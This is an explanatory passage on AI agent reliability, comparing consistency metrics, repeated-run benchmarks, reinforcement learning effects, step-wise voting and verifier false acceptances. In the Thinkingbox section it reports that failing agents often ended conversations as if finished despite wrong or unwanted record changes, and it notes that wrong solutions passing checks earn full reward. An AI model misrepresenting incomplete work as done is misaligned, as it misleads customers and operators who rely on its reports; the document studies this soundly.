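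The corrected formula has a small bias of its own. If the true success rate on a task is p, the expected score after K runs is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average. Rabanser and colleagues reasonably chose to describe the runs they had observed, but the result is not an estimate of how the agent would behave over many more runs.

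A larger problem is that the formula gives repeated failure the same score as repeated success. On Princeton's tracker, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of its tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other 14. An agent that solves 50.3% has the lowest consistency, 0.55. If a model goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its true consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, even though every customer with that request now has a better chance of getting it solved. Some of the slow growth in consistency is therefore to be expected as models start to solve harder tasks.

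The growth of accuracy is also hard to compare directly with that of overall reliability, because reliability scores vary less. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score, and every agent scores at least 0.84 for it, so even a poor agent starts fairly high and has little room to improve. The conclusion that recent models remain inconsistent does not depend on this comparison, since the most accurate agent has an outcome consistency of only 0.85.

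Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway, making separate reliability measures unnecessary. They accept this for a model that is always right, but reply that no current model is close to that on realistic tasks. At equal accuracy, an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one whose failures vary between runs, because the operator can identify those tasks and give them to people. They also accept that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas in every run would score well on consistency but be of little use. Identical outputs would also be of little use to a best-of-N system, which needs candidates that differ.

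### 507 business workflows with 20 attempts each

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 workflows from online retail, hotel booking, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. In each workflow, a simulated user makes a request, often leaving out something the agent needs to know. The agent has to ask for any missing information, follow the organisation's written policy, and use software tools to change the right records.

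When the conversation ends, a program compares the benchmark's database with the correct one and fails the attempt if any change is wrong, missing or unwanted. The agent may take any route to the correct state. For 30 workflows, a language model also checks that the final message meets a requirement, such as keeping a hotel's confidential classification secret. Every model attempted every workflow 20 times, making 10,140 attempts per model, and each attempt started from a fresh copy of the database.

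| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Reported pass^20 | Workflows solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 (25.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 (45.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 (13.4%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 (7.5%) |

The last two columns differ because Li and colleagues report a plug-in estimate of pass^20, which raises the observed success rate on each workflow to the power 20. A workflow that a model solved in 19 of 20 runs contributes 0.95^20, or 36% of a success. The unbiased formula gives such a workflow zero, so with 20 runs it yields the share of workflows solved every time. Li and colleagues preferred the plug-in estimate because it still separates models on difficult workflows that none of them solves every time. But it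 can give a misleading impression of success, as with Grok-4.3, which has a reported pass^20 of 0.72% but solved no workflow in all 20 runs.

The figure for Claude Opus 5 appears to be an exception. Its reported pass^20 of 47.53% is exactly the share of workflows that it solved every time. The plug-in estimate would equal that share only if the model had solved no workflow in 16, 17, 18 or 19 of its runs. That is unlikely, because it solved 160 workflows in some runs but not all, averaging about 12 successes each. The reported figure is probably the exact share, in which case the plug-in estimate would be higher. The last column is therefore safer for comparing models.

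The pass@1 figures of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are less than a percentage point apart, well within the margin of error, but Astra solved 231 workflows every time and Kimi-K3 only 68. Astra never solved 147 workflows, while Kimi-K3 never solved 31. Astra's runs had mixed outcomes on the remaining 129 workflows, compared with 408, or four in five, for Kimi-K3. Astra resembles agent B and Kimi-K3 resembles agent A, the two agents with the same pass@1, though the real models are less extreme.

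Astra and Kimi-K3 have about the same pass@1, so a customer who brings one randomly chosen request has about the same chance of success with either model. The argument from the single customer therefore supports a high success rate per run, but does not by itself favour Astra. Astra's consistency is more useful to the business. If the same workflows recur and the business knows which ones Astra handles well, it can give those to Astra and the rest to its staff. It could safely hand over far fewer workflows to Kimi-K3.

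A business that can check results perfectly and discard failed attempts would do better with Kimi-K3. With 20 attempts per request, Kimi-K3 would produce at least one correct result on 93.9% of the workflows, compared with 71.0% for Astra. Which model is better therefore depends on whether the business has such a check and can undo failed attempts.

Failed attempts on Thinkingbox were often hard to recognise. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 of them, from 12 models. In 81%, the agent had changed some records and then ended the conversation as if it had finished, without asking anything further. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error, so the customer would have little reason to suspect a problem. In 43% of the failed attempts, the database contained changes that should not have been there.

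Some of the variation between runs may come from the test itself. The simulated user, a smaller OpenAI model, words its replies differently each time. The agents also ran at temperature 1 where the model allowed it, while Rabanser and colleagues used 0. Two model judges flagged 6.3% of the simulated user's follow-up messages for claims that its instructions did not support, but human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of those flags, so the true rate may be lower. Li and colleagues also counted technical errors as failures. Customers' wording varies and servers fail in real deployments too, but in a test these make it harder to tell how much of the inconsistency comes from the model.

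In other ways the benchmark is lenient. For 477 of the 507 workflows, it does not check what the agent told the customer. An agent that updated the records correctly but misstated the refund policy would pass, even though Air Canada lost its case over a false statement about refunds. The simulated users also stay cooperative and never change their minds. Li and colleagues do not claim that the workflows represent ordinary office work, so a business could see a higher or lower success rate with its own requests.

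### Repeating the runs that benchmarks count as passes

Thinkingbox was built for repeated runs, but many benchmark scores come from a single run per task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such scores are by running five models five times each on 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments. The benchmark sorts results into passes, partial successes and failures. The share of tasks that changed category between runs ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

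GPT-5.6 Sol originally got full marks on a benchmark task that required it to annotate a genetic variant for clinical use. In five repeats, it got full marks three times and zero twice, even though the prompt already contained the expected value. A patient whose annotation came from one of the two failed runs would not be helped by the three successful ones.

Sediqin and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on a larger set of 87 tasks. It passed 24 of them at least once, but only 12 all five times. A benchmark that ran each task once could credit the model with any of the 24, and nobody could tell from the score which ones it would pass again.

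With only five repeats, the measured rate of instability can vary considerably between sets of runs. On the 87 tasks, 25.3% of Sonnet 4.6's results changed category. At that rate, a second set of runs on the 50 tasks drawn from those 87 should have produced about 13 unstable tasks, but it produced 23. The researchers report both sets. Newer models were not always more stable. On the 50 tasks, 38% of Claude Opus 5.5's results changed category, compared with 22% of Claude Opus 5's.

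The researchers then used Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks and grades each run as a pass or a failure. They took five public runs per task from each of five models and treated the earliest as the one that counted. The earliest run passed in 180 cases, and in 68 of these at least one of the other runs failed. For Claude Fable 5.1, this was true of 21 of 43 passes. Sediqin and colleagues observe that the passing run was the better one for every model, but this follows from the scoring, since no other run can score higher than a pass.

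Stability alone does not make a pass trustworthy. Gemini 3.6 Flash got full marks for one task in the original run and zero in all five repeats. The researchers' rules classed the result as stable because the repeats agreed with each other, and it passed their other checks. They note that requiring the repeats to match the original score would have excluded this result. Like the outcome-consistency score, their rule measured whether runs agreed, but users need the runs to be correct.

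### Rare failures at scale

A failure rate that sounds negligible for one person can still harm many. If an agent fails once in 100,000 uses, a million uses will produce about ten failures:

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

If ten failures are expected and failures are independent, the actual number will usually be between about 4 and 16, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. In a million uses, an agent that works 99.9% of the time would fail about 1,000 times, and one that works 99% of the time about 10,000 times. An agent that failed as often as Claude Opus 5 did on Thinkingbox would fail 335,000 times.

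Rabanser and colleagues cite two targets from safety engineering. They give a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000 for SIL 4, the strictest level in an international standard for electronic safety systems. They also cite a US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A fleet that flew ten million hours a year would meet that target if it had one such error in a century.

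These targets cover dangerous or catastrophic failures, so they cannot be compared directly with a benchmark's failure rate, which counts a wrong booking date the same as a deleted database. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point with two imaginary file-management agents that both succeed 80% of the time. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder and the other sometimes permanently deletes documents, so few people would consider them equally reliable.

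They calculate the safety score by multiplying the probability of a rule violation by the average severity of violations, then subtracting the result from 1. They keep this score out of the overall average so that good results elsewhere cannot hide rare disasters. But the safety score is also an average. An agent that causes the most severe kind of harm in 1% of its tasks would score 0.99, and over a million tasks it would cause that harm 10,000 times.

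Supporters of repeated sampling can use the same arithmetic. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds on 70% of them fails ten times in a row with probability 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. With a faultless check, ten attempts would therefore meet a failure limit of 1 in 100,000, which no agent in these experiments comes near in a single run. In practice, the check would have to let through a wrong result less than once in 100,000 requests, and the attempts could not keep failing for the same reason.

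Showing that a system meets such a limit is difficult whether it uses one run or many. If an agent completes a task 20 times without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence takes about 300,000 independent runs with no failures. Li and colleagues made 10,140 attempts per model across 507 workflows, which is plenty to show that current agents are unreliable but far too few to certify a reliable one.

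## The view that selection should be used to make the single run reliable

An operator who needs every run to succeed can still benefit from sampling many outputs, as long as the failures happen before the customer's run or within a step where they do no harm. A developer can run a model many times on practice problems, keep the outputs that pass a check, and train the model on them. An operator can also have the model propose each step of a task several times and carry out only the proposal that wins a vote. In both cases the customer gets a single run, which the selection should make more reliable.

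### Training a model on its own selected outputs

The simplest method is rejection sampling. The developer starts with problems whose solutions a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the program discards the wrong ones. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rest, adjusting its parameters to make those solutions more probable. Hosseini and colleagues describe one version that goes through these steps once and another, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), that repeats them with the improved model.

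Their own method, V-STaR, also uses the failures. In each of three rounds, the model wrote 16 solutions per problem. The model then trained on the correct ones, and a verifier learned from pairs of a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem to prefer the correct one. On grade-school maths, V-STaR with 7 billion parameters outperformed a Llama 2 model ten times larger. But the verifier chose each answer from 64 candidates, so V-STaR combines training with best-of-N rather than replacing best-of-N.

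A developer can also train a model to imitate best-of-N in a single output, which is called distillation. The model writes N outputs for each practice prompt, and the developer trains it only on the highest-scoring one. With a faultless check, a model that imitated best-of-10 perfectly would raise its single-run success rate from 30% to 97% on one problem, but only from 0.5% to 5% on a much harder one.

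Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards uses the wrong solutions too. The model writes a group of solutions to a problem, and a program gives each correct one a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. GRPO, a common algorithm of this type, then compares each reward r_i with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes solutions with a positive A_i more probable and those with a negative A_i less probable. If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one gets an A_i of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. The average reward equals pass@1 on the practice problems, so this method directly trains the success rate of a single run. However, a wrong solution that passes the check earns the same reward as a correct one.

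### Higher pass@1, lower coverage

Reinforcement learning can make a single run better while making a large pool of runs worse. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on maths, programming and visual problems before and after such training, drawing up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models did better with one sample, but the original (base) models overtook them as the number of samples grew. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 samples.

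The researchers also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as they trained it with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 other problems from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1, practice problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

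The first 150 steps more than doubled the success rate of a single run on new problems and lowered coverage by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised single-run success by 16 points on the practice problems but by only 3 on new ones, and lowered coverage by more than 4 points. A developer who cares only about single runs would therefore gain little from the later steps.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. On the 30 problems of a 2024 maths contest, the base model solved 23 at least once, while the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On another benchmark, training increased both the number of problems the model solved nearly every time and the number it never solved. The model became less like agent A, which sometimes succeeds on every task, and more like agent B, which always succeeds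 on some tasks and never on others.

Lucky guesses probably do not explain the base models' high coverage. The researchers read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved, and found at least one with sound reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Raising the temperature to make the trained model's outputs as varied as the base model's did not restore the lost coverage. A model did have higher coverage than its base model at every number of samples when it was trained on solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

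The researchers' own results show that coverage does not always fall. They tried six reinforcement learning algorithms on the Omni-MATH problems, and three of them raised pass@256 on new problems slightly above the base model's. All six raised it slightly on MATH500, an easier set on which the base model already had 96.2% coverage. However, the GRPO figures here are from step 150, and GRPO lost coverage on both sets when training continued.

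### Pass@k inversion and a possible repair

Zhou calls this pattern "pass@k inversion" and blames it on the small number of solutions the model writes per problem during training. If training could take every possible solution into account, correct ones would become more probable on any problem where the model had some chance of success. But when the model writes eight solutions per problem and solves a given problem 1% of the time, 92% of the groups contain no correct solution. The model learns nothing from those groups, while training on easier problems keeps changing the same parameters. Those changes may make a correct solution to the harder problem so improbable that the model never writes one to learn from.

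To test this explanation, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times, using different random seeds, and then repeated the training with a safeguard called per-problem base anchoring. The base model first attempts each practice problem eight times. GRPO trains as usual on the problems it solves at least once. On the rest, training only penalises the model for moving away from the base model's behaviour. The coverage figures below are for new Omni-MATH problems, averaged over the three runs.

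| Samples per problem | Base model | GRPO | GRPO with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |

The overall inversion is small. Ordinary GRPO was ahead of the base model at 64 samples and only 0.8 points behind at 256, about as much as results varied between runs. There was no inversion on MATH500. A single run that Zhou stopped after 300 of the planned 1,000 updates had a pass@1 of 25.0% and a pass@256 of 70.2%, so stopping early may avoid most of the problem without any safeguard.

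The damage looks much larger on Zhou's "boundary" problems, which the base model rarely solves in one attempt but may well solve in 256. On a separate set of 3,000 problems, GRPO cut coverage of the boundary problems by 39 points, while GRPO with anchoring raised it by about 2. Zhou counts 654 boundary problems that the base model solved but the GRPO model did not, compared with 91 when anchoring was used. Another of Zhou's tables lists only 201 such losses for GRPO across all types of problem. The two counts cannot both be right for the same set, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

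Zhou's experiment may also not independently confirm the earlier one. Zhou's first GRPO run has exactly the same pass@1 and pass@256 on both test sets as Yue and colleagues' model after 150 steps. Yet Zhou describes 1,000 updates with twice as many problems in each. Two separate training runs are very unlikely to agree so closely.

In both experiments, the trained model is clearly the better choice for someone who needs a single good run. A customer who receives one answer is unaffected when the model's 256th attempt becomes less useful. That decline matters to an operator who draws hundreds of samples and has a good way to check them, and to a developer who plans another round of training, since a model cannot learn from problems it never solves.

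Yue and colleagues' result suggests a limit on what this training can do for the single run. If it only concentrates abilities that the base model already has, pass@1 on the new Omni-MATH problems could rise no higher than roughly the base model's coverage, which was 69% with 256 samples. All six algorithms fell 41 to 45 points short of that. Zhou's safeguard narrows the gap slightly, if the figures hold up. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model and these are hard problems, so the percentages are a poor guide to the best models of 2026, but training did not turn high coverage into a dependable single run in either experiment.

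### Voting at each step

Even a well-trained model has trouble with long tasks because its errors compound, as Brooker describes. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps in a row with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a million steps, the probability is practically zero. A 90% chance of completing them all without a mistake would require an error rate of about one in ten million per step.

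In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) select among outputs at every step. Their system, MAKER, repeatedly asks the model for the next step, counts identical answers as votes, and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. The method needs no separate verifier, but the correct answer has to be the most common one.

The chance that the vote picks the correct answer has a simple formula if there are only two competing answers, the correct one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k correct ones, so its probability is p^(w + k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping correct and wrong votes gives a mirror-image sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w + k). The winning sequence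 is more probable than its mirror image by a factor of (p / (1 − p))^k. This factor doesn't depend on w, so it is also the ratio between the total chances of a correct and a wrong result. Therefore:

P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

P(all s steps correct) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

The table shows this for a task with 1,048,575 steps and p = 0.99. The number of votes comes from a related formula, which gives an average of about k / (2p − 1) votes per step when errors are rare.

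| Required lead k | Chance of error per step | Chance that all steps are correct | Votes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.1 million |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.2 million |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.3 million |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes a third more compute and makes success almost certain, where failure had been likely. The lead needed grows slowly with the length of the task. For a 95% chance of success at p = 0.99, a task a thousand times longer would need a lead of six votes instead of four.

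Selecting at each step can take far fewer model calls than selecting among finished runs. Suppose that a task has 100 steps, each with a 99% success rate. Ten complete runs have a 99% chance of including a correct one, but they take up to 1,000 model calls, and finding the correct run requires a faultless check. Voting at each step until one answer leads by two also gives a 99% chance of success, with about 204 calls and no separate check. On the million-step task, no feasible number of complete runs would include a correct one for best-of-N to select.

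Voting works only if each call covers few steps, because a vote is correct only when every step in it is right, and that becomes rare as the number of steps grows. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, giving each call 1,000 steps at 99% accuracy per step would make every step about 23,000 times more expensive for the same lead in votes. Voting also lowers accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. If the model gives the correct one of two answers only 40% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three picks the correct one only 23% of the time.

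### One million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). In earlier experiments the researchers cite, models that wrote out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks but failed with more.

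In MAKER, each model call handled a single move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The researchers first estimated the error rates of several models on a sample of moves. Small models without extended reasoning cost much less than more advanced ones and had comparable error rates, so the researchers chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and required a lead of three votes.

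MAKER made every move correctly. It needed at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. Few moves needed many more than three, so nearly all of the cost came from the first three rounds. The researchers estimated that using gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

MAKER succeeded partly because it discarded suspicious answers before counting the votes, namely those that were longer than 750 tokens or did not follow the required format. The model was wrong in about 1 in 1,000 short responses, but in about 1 in 10 responses longer than roughly 700 tokens. When the researchers kept the long responses and repaired the badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than independent errors would explain. One move took 18 rounds of sampling for no apparent reason.

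The puzzle suits this method unusually well because every move is short and has one correct answer. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan, and a simple program could solve the puzzle without a language model. The researchers acknowledge these points and say they wanted to test whether a model can carry out instructions without error, separately from whether it can find a good plan. They also assumed that errors were independent from step to step, which they considered reasonable because the steps were so alike. They warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate could ruin a long task.

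The experiment therefore shows that voting can make a chain of small, well-defined steps extremely reliable, even with a cheap model. Much office work does not consist of such steps. An agent that handles a refund may have to work out what the customer wants and which policy applies, and two equally good emails to the customer would not match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model judge whether two answers mean the same, and letting agents vote on how to divide up a task. They report promising first results from voting on how to divide up the multiplication of large numbers, but that task also has exact answers.

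### Why computer-use agents fail at tasks they have already solved

Voting helps when a failure comes from a chance error in a step, but an agent may also fail because it misunderstands the request or chooses a fragile plan. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. They used OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday software tasks, to study agents that operate a desktop computer. One agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% all ten times.

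The researchers first removed the randomness from three smaller models by setting the temperature to 0 and making the server's arithmetic repeatable. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts (pass^3) rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. All three still solved some tasks in one attempt and failed them in another. A model that always responds to the same screen in the same way can still behave differently if the screen changes slightly. Making the models follow the same written plan in every attempt did not consistently help either.

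The researchers tested three stronger models, changing the screen, the instructions or the help the agent received. The table gives pass^3 in each case.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, no specific feedback | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
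| Up to five retries with specific feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified instructions and a plan revised after earlier runs | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 and Claude slightly more than five retries did. Much of these two models' apparent inconsistency came from requests that had several reasonable readings when the benchmark accepted only some of them. Kimi gained far more from retries than from clearer instructions, so its failures seem to have had other causes. Retries with specific feedback worked best for Claude and Kimi, and nearly best for GPT-5.

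An operator could not simply copy these improvements. The researchers clarified the instructions using the benchmark's grading script, which states exactly what counts as success. The simulated user who gave feedback could also see the grading results. In ordinary work, the agent would have to ask the customer what she meant, and she might not notice a mistake in time to correct it. The experiments show how much unreliability comes from unclear requests, but a real customer's answers would probably remove less of it.

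The revised plans come closest to using selection to improve a single run without retraining the model. The agent attempted a task several times, and a model compared the successful and failed attempts and wrote a plan for later runs. The researchers then repeated the process to revise the plan. With clarified instructions but no plan, pass^3 was 57.6% for GPT-5 and 67.3% for Claude. GPT-5's rose to 61.8% with the first plan and 65.1% with the second, while Claude's fell to 63.2% and then recovered to 66.2%. Claude tended to solve tasks with code, and the researchers suspect that this changed things on the computer that the comparing model could not easily see.

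This method also relied on the benchmark to identify successful attempts. An operator with a check that reliable could submit a successful attempt immediately, as long as the failed ones had done no damage. The plan is more valuable when the same request recurs, because the next customer could get a better first run.

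## How often the check accepts wrong answers, and the limit this sets

Both best-of-N and training on selected outputs depend on a verifier, and most verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers. How much this matters depends on how often the verifier errs and how often the model is right.

### From error rates to an accuracy ceiling

Suppose that a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt. The verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability t (the true-accept rate) and a wrong one with probability f (the false-accept rate). The system draws N candidates and submits a random one of those that the verifier accepts, or abstains if there are none. Iyengar derives the success rate of this system from two quantities:

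a = tp, the probability that a candidate is correct and the verifier accepts it

s = a + f(1 − p), the probability that the verifier accepts a candidate, right or wrong

The verifier rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − s)^N, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Any candidate it accepts is correct with probability a/s. Because the system chooses among the accepted candidates at random, this also holds for the one it submits. Therefore:

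P(success) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the success rate approaches a/s, the accuracy ceiling. More samples raise the chance that the verifier accepts an answer, but not the chance that an accepted answer is correct.

The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. Before the check, the odds that a candidate is correct are p to 1 − p. Acceptance by the verifier multiplies these odds by t/f:

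a / (s − a) = (t/f) × p / (1 − p)

A verifier with t = 0.95 and f = 0.05 therefore multiplies the odds by 19. If the model solves a task 20% of the time, the odds rise from 1:4 to 19:4, for a ceiling of 83%. If it solves the task 1% of the time, the odds rise from 1:99 to 19:99, for a ceiling of only 16%. The table shows the 20% case.

| Candidates | Correct submission | Wrong submission | Abstention |
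|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 4% | 77% |
| 10 | 77% | 16% | 7% |
| Unlimited | 83% | 17% | 0% |

Drawing ten candidates instead of one makes a correct submission four times as likely, but it does the same for a wrong one.

A 99.9% success rate means accepting 999 correct answers for every wrong one. Even if the verifier never rejects a correct answer (t = 1), a model that is right 70% of the time needs a verifier that accepts at most about one in 430 wrong answers. If the model is right only 10% of the time, the limit is about one in 9,000. A less reliable model therefore needs a stricter verifier. To be 95% confident that a verifier meets the one-in-9,000 limit, a tester would have to see it reject about 27,000 independent wrong answers in a row.

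Rare false acceptances lower the success rate only slightly when the pool is small. Iyengar proves that the loss is at most N × f, the number of candidates times the false acceptance rate, compared with a verifier that accepts the same correct answers and no wrong ones. With ten candidates and one false acceptance per 9,000 wrong answers, the loss is at most about 0.1 percentage points. If a verifier accepts at least 5% of wrong answers on every task, and correct ones at least as often, a hundred samples bring the success rate within one percentage point of its ceiling, while coverage can keep rising for thousands of samples.

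Differences in difficulty between tasks lower the ceiling further. If the model solves half of the tasks 39% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its average is still 20%, but with the same verifier the ceiling is 92% on the easier half and 16% on the harder half. The overall ceiling is therefore 54%, compared with 83% when all tasks are equally hard. The share of submissions that are wrong now grows with the number of samples, from 17% with one candidate to 32% with ten and 46% with an unlimited number. This happens because the verifier soon accepts an answer to most of the easier tasks, so most later submissions are wrong answers to the harder ones.

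### Programs that pass the tests but are wrong

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured false acceptances in programming. They used HumanEval, the problems on which Chen and colleagues had tested Codex, and MBPP, another set of simple programming problems. Each problem comes with a few tests, which they used as the verifier. They counted a program as correct only if it also passed much more thorough tests that other researchers had written. They drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

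The mistakes that got past the original tests were often ordinary bugs. In a problem about finding the positive numbers in a list, a model's program turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. Another program failed on an empty list, and a third was so slow that it timed out on larger inputs.

Among the programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often. This can prevent a weak model from ever catching up with a strong one. If 85% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct and the strong model is right on 90% of its first attempts, the weak model will stay behind however many programs it writes. Stroebl and colleagues found that, for this reason, several models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

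They point out that they would have missed the gap if they had selected and graded answers with the same tests. This is a reason to be cautious about results in which weaker models overtake stronger ones through repeated sampling. Brown and colleagues similarly warn that the tests behind their own software results can accept wrong programs or reject correct ones, because such tests check a program's behavior without examining its code.

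The size of the effect depends heavily on the tests. Stroebl and colleagues trace most of it to a subset of problems with poor tests. Iyengar ran 80,403 contest programs against the example tests published with each problem and then against the full set, and found a similar pattern. On most problems the example tests accepted no wrong programs, but on a few they accepted many. Some of the errors on HumanEval and MBPP are debatable, because the problem descriptions often don't define the correct output for unusual inputs.

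Stroebl and colleagues also observed that the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, as in the example with easier and harder tasks. It rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gradually for the Code Llama models, and they found no intuitive explanation for the difference. If a wrong program does much more harm than a correct one does good, the best number of attempts can be very small or zero.

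### Better models, more convincing mistakes

Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accept and found that it rises as models improve. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this share was almost perfectly correlated with ability. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' work, but their main comparison is about the share of accepted programs that are wrong. That share falls as models improve, which is why the two results look opposite.

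Both can be true because better models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, each writes 10,000 programs, and the original tests accept wrong programs at the two rates Iyengar measured. The original tests accept every correct program because the thorough tests include them.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 1,000 | 9,000 |
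| Wrong programs | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong programs that pass | 135 | 310 |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 11.9% | 3.3% |

The strong model's wrong programs are about 20 times as likely to pass the tests as the weak model's, but its passing programs are still more likely to be correct. If all the problems were equally hard, these rates would cap the weak model at 88%, below the 90% that the strong model reaches on its first attempt.

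The rate is probably higher because a strong model's remaining mistakes are subtle. A weak model often writes programs that fail on any input, while a strong one may write a program that fails only on an empty list. Passing the same tests is therefore much stronger evidence that a weak model's program is correct. It multiplies the odds of correctness by 67 for Vicuna-7B but by only about 3 for GPT-4o. An operator who switches to a better model has to measure the verifier's errors again.

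With a reward model, the operator can adjust the threshold score for accepting an answer. Iyengar used 19 reward models to check answers from two Llama models on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from the larger Llama more often than from the smaller one. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each Llama's correct answers passed, only 9 did, about what chance would produce. This adjustment isn't possible with a set of tests that a program either passes or fails.

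### Why a correct candidate is not enough

A pool of outputs can contain a correct answer without any evidence of which one it is. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves this with an example in which a model picks one of M options at random, and every option is correct except one. The model picks the same way no matter which option is wrong, so its choices give no evidence about which options are correct.

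Given any two options, A and B, a selector that doesn't know which is wrong chooses A with some fixed probability q. It does better than chance when B is wrong only if q is above one half, and when A is wrong only if q is below one half, so it can't do better than chance in both cases. Drawing more samples doesn't help, even though almost every pool contains a correct option.

The same reasoning applies when correct answers are rare. If a model guesses a four-digit code 100,000 times, the correct code will almost certainly be among the guesses. A person who has only the list of guesses still has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. Trying the codes on the lock would identify the correct one, because the lock provides information that the list doesn't.

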